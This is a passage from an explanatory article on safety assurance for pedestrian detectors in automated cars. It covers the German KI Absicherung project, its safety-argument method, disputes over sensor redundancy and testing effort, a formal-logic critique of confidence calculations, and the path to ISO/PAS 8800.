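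They also propose a way to avoid the labelling costs, which make up the entire Wuppertal bill. A statistical model can estimate each sensor's error rate from how often the sensors in a fleet of cars agree and disagree, without anyone marking the true objects. However, the estimates are only right if the model correctly describes how the sensors' errors depend on each other.

The two groups agree on the mathematics but differ on whether a manufacturer may assume that sensors of different kinds fail almost independently. The Munich group considered weak dependence plausible and called for research on it. Gottschalk and his co-authors want it demonstrated, and they calculate that this would take a test as large as the original one. Berk and colleagues had already conceded in their 2017 paper that showing a low correlation would probably take a larger test, but they did not say how large.

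### Camera and lidar on real roads

More recent road data bear on the disputed assumption. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects. They do not report a correlation, but one follows from their shares:

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | Correlation |
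|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% | 0.31 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |

Distance is one shared cause, since a faraway object covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. Even close to the car, the correlation is far above the 0.01 that already removes most of the saving. These were research detectors with very high miss rates, and Cao and colleagues looked only at missed objects, so the figures may not carry over to a production system whose errors are rare. But they make it hard to assume weak dependence just because the sensors work differently.

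Some shared causes of failure are unrelated to how hard an object is to see. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when low sun blinds the camera and the radar keeps working. That assumption can be wrong when software delays or freezes the sensor data before the car combines it, or when a calibration error shifts the sensors' positions relative to each other while each one still appears to work normally. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example outside perception, a slippery road that impairs steering and braking at the same time.

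Betschinske and colleagues, who worked at TU Darmstadt with funding from Continental, consider redundancy a legitimate way to shorten test drives if engineers know the system's internals well enough to find shared causes of failure. They also say that building a second, fully independent channel for a complex function usually costs too much. None of the approaches they reviewed can fully replace driving on real roads.

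### What Gottschalk thinks testing can prove

Gottschalk and his co-authors conclude only that "direct and assumption-free" evidence of safety is largely infeasible with present technology, not that automated cars are unsafe. They believe such cars could drive better than people, at least in the long run, but write that the belief of experts who love technology is no substitute for evidence.

They also reject the opposite conclusion, that manufacturers should put cars on the road and judge the risk afterwards from the accidents of a large fleet. They suggest combining redundancy, which may moderately reduce the amount of test data needed, with other methods. Simulated images could supply more test data, and uncertainty measures like those behind the group's meta classifiers could help choose which recordings people should label. They consider safety arguments based on indirect evidence reasonable,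 provided someone can check the assumptions and does so.

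## The project's safety argument and its effect on standards and certification

KI Absicherung's method builds a safety argument from many small pieces of indirect evidence. *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the method as identifying the weaknesses of an AI function, making them measurable and reducing them. Blank, Hüger and their two co-authors worked at Bosch, Cariad (Volkswagen's software company), Fraunhofer IAIS and BMW.

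### From a safety goal to a test result

The argument is a tree with a safety goal at the top, requirements for the detector below it, and test results at the bottom. The partners drew it in Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of diagramming safety arguments.

They began with the driving situation, an urban junction, and recorded what a car could encounter there, such as road users, weather and lighting, in a structured vocabulary that software can read. According to Nagel, they also held a workshop in December 2019 to agree on when a pedestrian counts as relevant.

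The consortium took counts of real traffic into account when it specified new synthetic images. Gimm and Schicktanz report that the project's datasets had fewer pedestrians than real ones such as KITTI, so DLR counted road users at its research junction in Braunschweig. Pedestrians made up 5.2 to 5.8 percent of the 200,000 to 330,000 road users per week.

Dangerous scenes were much rarer. In two weeks of recordings, with about 700,000 tracked road users, DLR found 408 vehicles making an illegal U-turn. There were only seven cases in which one of them crossed the path of a pedestrian or cyclist within two seconds of that person. DLR recreated the most critical scene synthetically.

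The safety goal was to detect every relevant pedestrian in time. To find out how the car could fail, the partners used STPA, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions. The central one was failing to brake when a pedestrian is in the zone that is critical at the car's current speed.

From there, the partners worked back to the network. In Nagel's account, a "loss scenario" combines a weakness of the network with an event that triggers it, and describes the possible consequences. Each scenario leads to a requirement for the detector. The partners split the requirements until each covered a single point, then chose metrics to check whether a detector meets them.

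In *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, a talk given for the supplier Continental, Schwalbe (2023) lists the known weaknesses of perception DNNs. Some are in the network itself, such as unreliable confidence scores and brittleness, meaning that small disturbances in an image can change the output. Others are in the data, such as wrong labels or images that do not represent the streets where the car will drive.

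Safety engineers and the developers of the technical methods examined these weaknesses together in groups called evidence workstreams. In the group on brittleness, Valeo's engineers chose which methods to study and drafted that branch of the safety argument. The group tested a basic network and one that a partner had trained on deliberately altered images. It measured how far each network's performance fell under strong sunlight, random noise and motion blur, compared with undisturbed images. The results were included in the branch as evidence.

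Valeo proposed "safety contracts" to connect the branches of the safety argument. Each contract guarantees that the detector meets one requirement, and the higher-level argument relies on that guarantee without repeating the reasons for it. Separate teams can then work on different branches. At the end of 2020, the partners were still discussing what a guarantee can mean for a network whose outputs are inherently uncertain.

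The consortium left Valeo's draft branch on a method called Meta LRP out of the safety argument because there was no experimental evidence that the idea was feasible. In the first half of 2021, it abandoned its original plan to develop three separate lines of proof, which had turned out to be less promising than expected.

### A branch for the woman at the junction

The hypothetical branch below applies the project's method to unreliable confidence scores and uses the Wuppertal group's meta classifier as the countermeasure.

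| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Driving situation | An urban junction at dusk, with parked vehicles that hide pedestrians |
| Safety goal | The car detects every relevant pedestrian early enough to brake or swerve |
| Unsafe control action | The car does not brake although the woman is in the critical zone |
| Known weakness | The detector gives her box a score of 0.05, and the software drops it |
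| Measurement | Engineers count how many correct boxes the software drops at a fixed number of false positives |
| Countermeasure | A meta classifier uses uncertainty measures to decide which boxes to keep |
| Test of the effect | Engineers repeat the count on new images of similar junctions |
| Evidence | They attach the result to the requirement that the software keeps correct boxes around relevant pedestrians |

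The KITTI experiment produced such a result, but it would be weak evidence for this junction. Schwalbe's criteria for a performance claim include representative test data and statistical significance, and the group did not test its meta classifier on unfamiliar streets.

According to Nagel, if a safety argument relies on a network's confidence, engineers also have to show that the confidence information is reliable, which was the subject of a separate workstream, and establish what the car uses it for and whether that use is safe. A car that brakes for every uncertain box will also brake for posters, but one that waits for a clearer image may brake too late for the woman.

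Even a convincing test would leave much of the safety goal unproved:

- **Every pedestrian:** The argument needs another branch for people around whom the detector proposes no box at all.
- **In time:** A correct box in one image does not show that the car has enough distance left to brake.
- **Rare errors:** Showing directly that the error rate is low enough would take far too much labelled data.

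Gimm and Schicktanz write that the responsible work package developed its procedure by example, without claiming a complete safety proof for any specific detector.

### Missing premises

Once the tree has many branches, someone has to judge how well they together support the goal. Valeo used Dempster-Shafer theory, which describes the strength of evidence with an interval instead of a single probability. If experts assign 0.7 to "the detector meets the requirement" and 0.1 to "it does not", and leave 0.2 undecided, the interval runs from 0.7 to 0.9, and its width represents their uncertainty.

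Valeo's engineers converted expert judgements about the lower goals into such values, combined them, and translated the result into a verdict on the top goal and a statement of how certain it was. They tried this on the brittleness branch, with two networks and two types of disturbance at three strengths each.

In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) show how this kind of calculation can mislead. They worked at Fraunhofer IKS, a KI Absicherung partner, but the Bavarian economics ministry funded the study, and they tested their own example argument rather than the consortium's.

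Cheng and colleagues call a detection safe only if the predicted box fully contains the labelled one. The usual measure, intersection over union, does not guarantee this. A predicted box can score above 0.5 and still leave part of the pedestrian outside, so a car that plans its path right up to the edge of the box might hit them. A much larger box that contains the whole pedestrian can be safe even if it scores below 0.5.

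To achieve this, they enlarge every predicted box by the largest factors needed on the training images. In their example, these are 1.9 for the width and 1.2 for the height. Their argument initially had two premises:

- **E1:** Any behaviour of the detector that holds on all training images also holds on all images in the driving situations for which it is intended.
- **E2:** On all training images, the enlarged boxes cover the labelled boxes.

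The goal, G1, was that the enlarged boxes cover the actual pedestrians in those driving situations. This looks plausible, but when the researchers translated the argument into logical formulas and checked it with a theorem prover, G1 did not follow. E2 is about labels, whereas G1 is about people. The proof needed two more premises:

- **E3:** On all training images, the labelled boxes cover the actual pedestrians.
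- **E4:** If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

E2, E3 and E4 together imply that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians on all training images. E1 extends this to the intended driving situations, which proves G1.

E4 is elementary geometry, but E3 can be false. If someone drew the label so tightly that it left out the woman's arm, the enlarged box could cover the whole label and still miss the arm. Including E3 in the tree shows that the manufacturer needs evidence of label quality.

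Formal checking can repair such gaps and force engineers to define terms like "detect", but it cannot make the premises true. Cheng and colleagues call E1 "extremely strong", and it fails if the detector behaves differently on an unfamiliar street. E2 fails if the detector misses even one pedestrian in the training images, because a missed pedestrian has no box to enlarge.

The missing premise can also make the combined confidence too high. Experts who are fully confident in E1 and E2 might calculate 100 percent confidence in G1, although G1 does not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a calculation gives only an upper limit. The same caution applies to Valeo's intervals, which reflect doubts about the branches in the tree but may not account for a missing branch.

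### From the project to ISO/PAS 8800

When KI Absicherung ended in June 2022, Fraunhofer IAIS wrote that the project had created an industry consensus on the method. The original aim was more modest. In Volkswagen's wording, reproduced in consortium member umlaut's final report, the findings were meant to support a consensus on a test strategy through contact with standards and certification bodies. Agreement within the consortium does not bind other manufacturers, so its wider effect depends largely on standards.

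Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the results would go to ASAM, an association that develops technical standards for the car industry, and to the committee for ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. Six months later, in December 2022, passing them to ASAM was still a recommendation. Gimm and Schicktanz wrote that the project's definitions for labels and metadata "should" serve as input for other projects or ASAM's OpenLABEL initiative.

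There is better evidence of participation in ISO/PAS 8800. Work on the specification began on 10 September 2021, while KI Absicherung was still running, according to *Road vehicles*, a project entry by the German standards institute DIN. Nagel writes that Valeo and other partners were helping to write it. Gimm and Schicktanz report that the project's concept for evidence-based safety arguments had already gone into the definition of the specification and into the mobility section of the German roadmap for AI standards, DIN/DKE's *Deutsche Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022).

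ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024, two and a half years after the project ended. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full international standard. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) describes safety-related properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to support "a convincing safety assurance claim" that there is no unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning in general rather than the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to contain detailed rules for uncertainty measures such as gradients or meta classifiers.

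ISO/PAS 8800's emphasis on a safety argument matches KI Absicherung's approach, but this alone does not show that the project influenced the standard, because the idea is much older. Schwalbe's definition of a safety case comes from a 1998 paper, and the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, already required one. Stronger evidence would be a passage in ISO/PAS 8800 traceable to the project, or an acknowledgment by the committee. The accounts of the project's contribution come from its own members, and they do not attribute any part of it to Gottschalk or Wuppertal.

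DIN's catalogue entry, *Road vehicles* (2024), still listed the specification as current in 2026. On 2 June 2026, the responsible ISO working group began a technical report on how to apply it, ISO/AWI TR 25016, with the planned title *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

DIN's brochure on implementing the German roadmap lists a separate specification on uncertainty in machine learning, DIN SPEC 92005, alongside ISO/PAS 8800. A later project, UncertAInty, is working towards an international technical specification on uncertainty, ISO/IEC TS 25223. Another later project, Safe AI Engineering, uses pedestrian detection as its example, as KI Absicherung did.

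### Certification and products

Nagel expected that manufacturers would struggle to get operating permits for future vehicles unless they had a way to show that their AI functions are safe. His list of Valeo's results contains detectors, synthetic laser-scanner data, safety mechanisms, publications and example arguments, but no certification.

The consortium presented its main results to the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, and was in touch with Zertifizierte KI ("certified AI"), a project funded by the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Neither contact amounted to approval of a detector, and the project's example safety argument would have been a poor basis for approval because it was incomplete.

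As of December 2022, Valeo planned to use the results in five product groups from 2025, including its Park4U parking system and Drive4U driving system. Engineers in Bietigheim-Bissingen would begin early development of the hardware products in 2023. The parent company in France would integrate and test the results for the software products in 2024. The plans did not include certifying a network on the basis of the project's safety argument.
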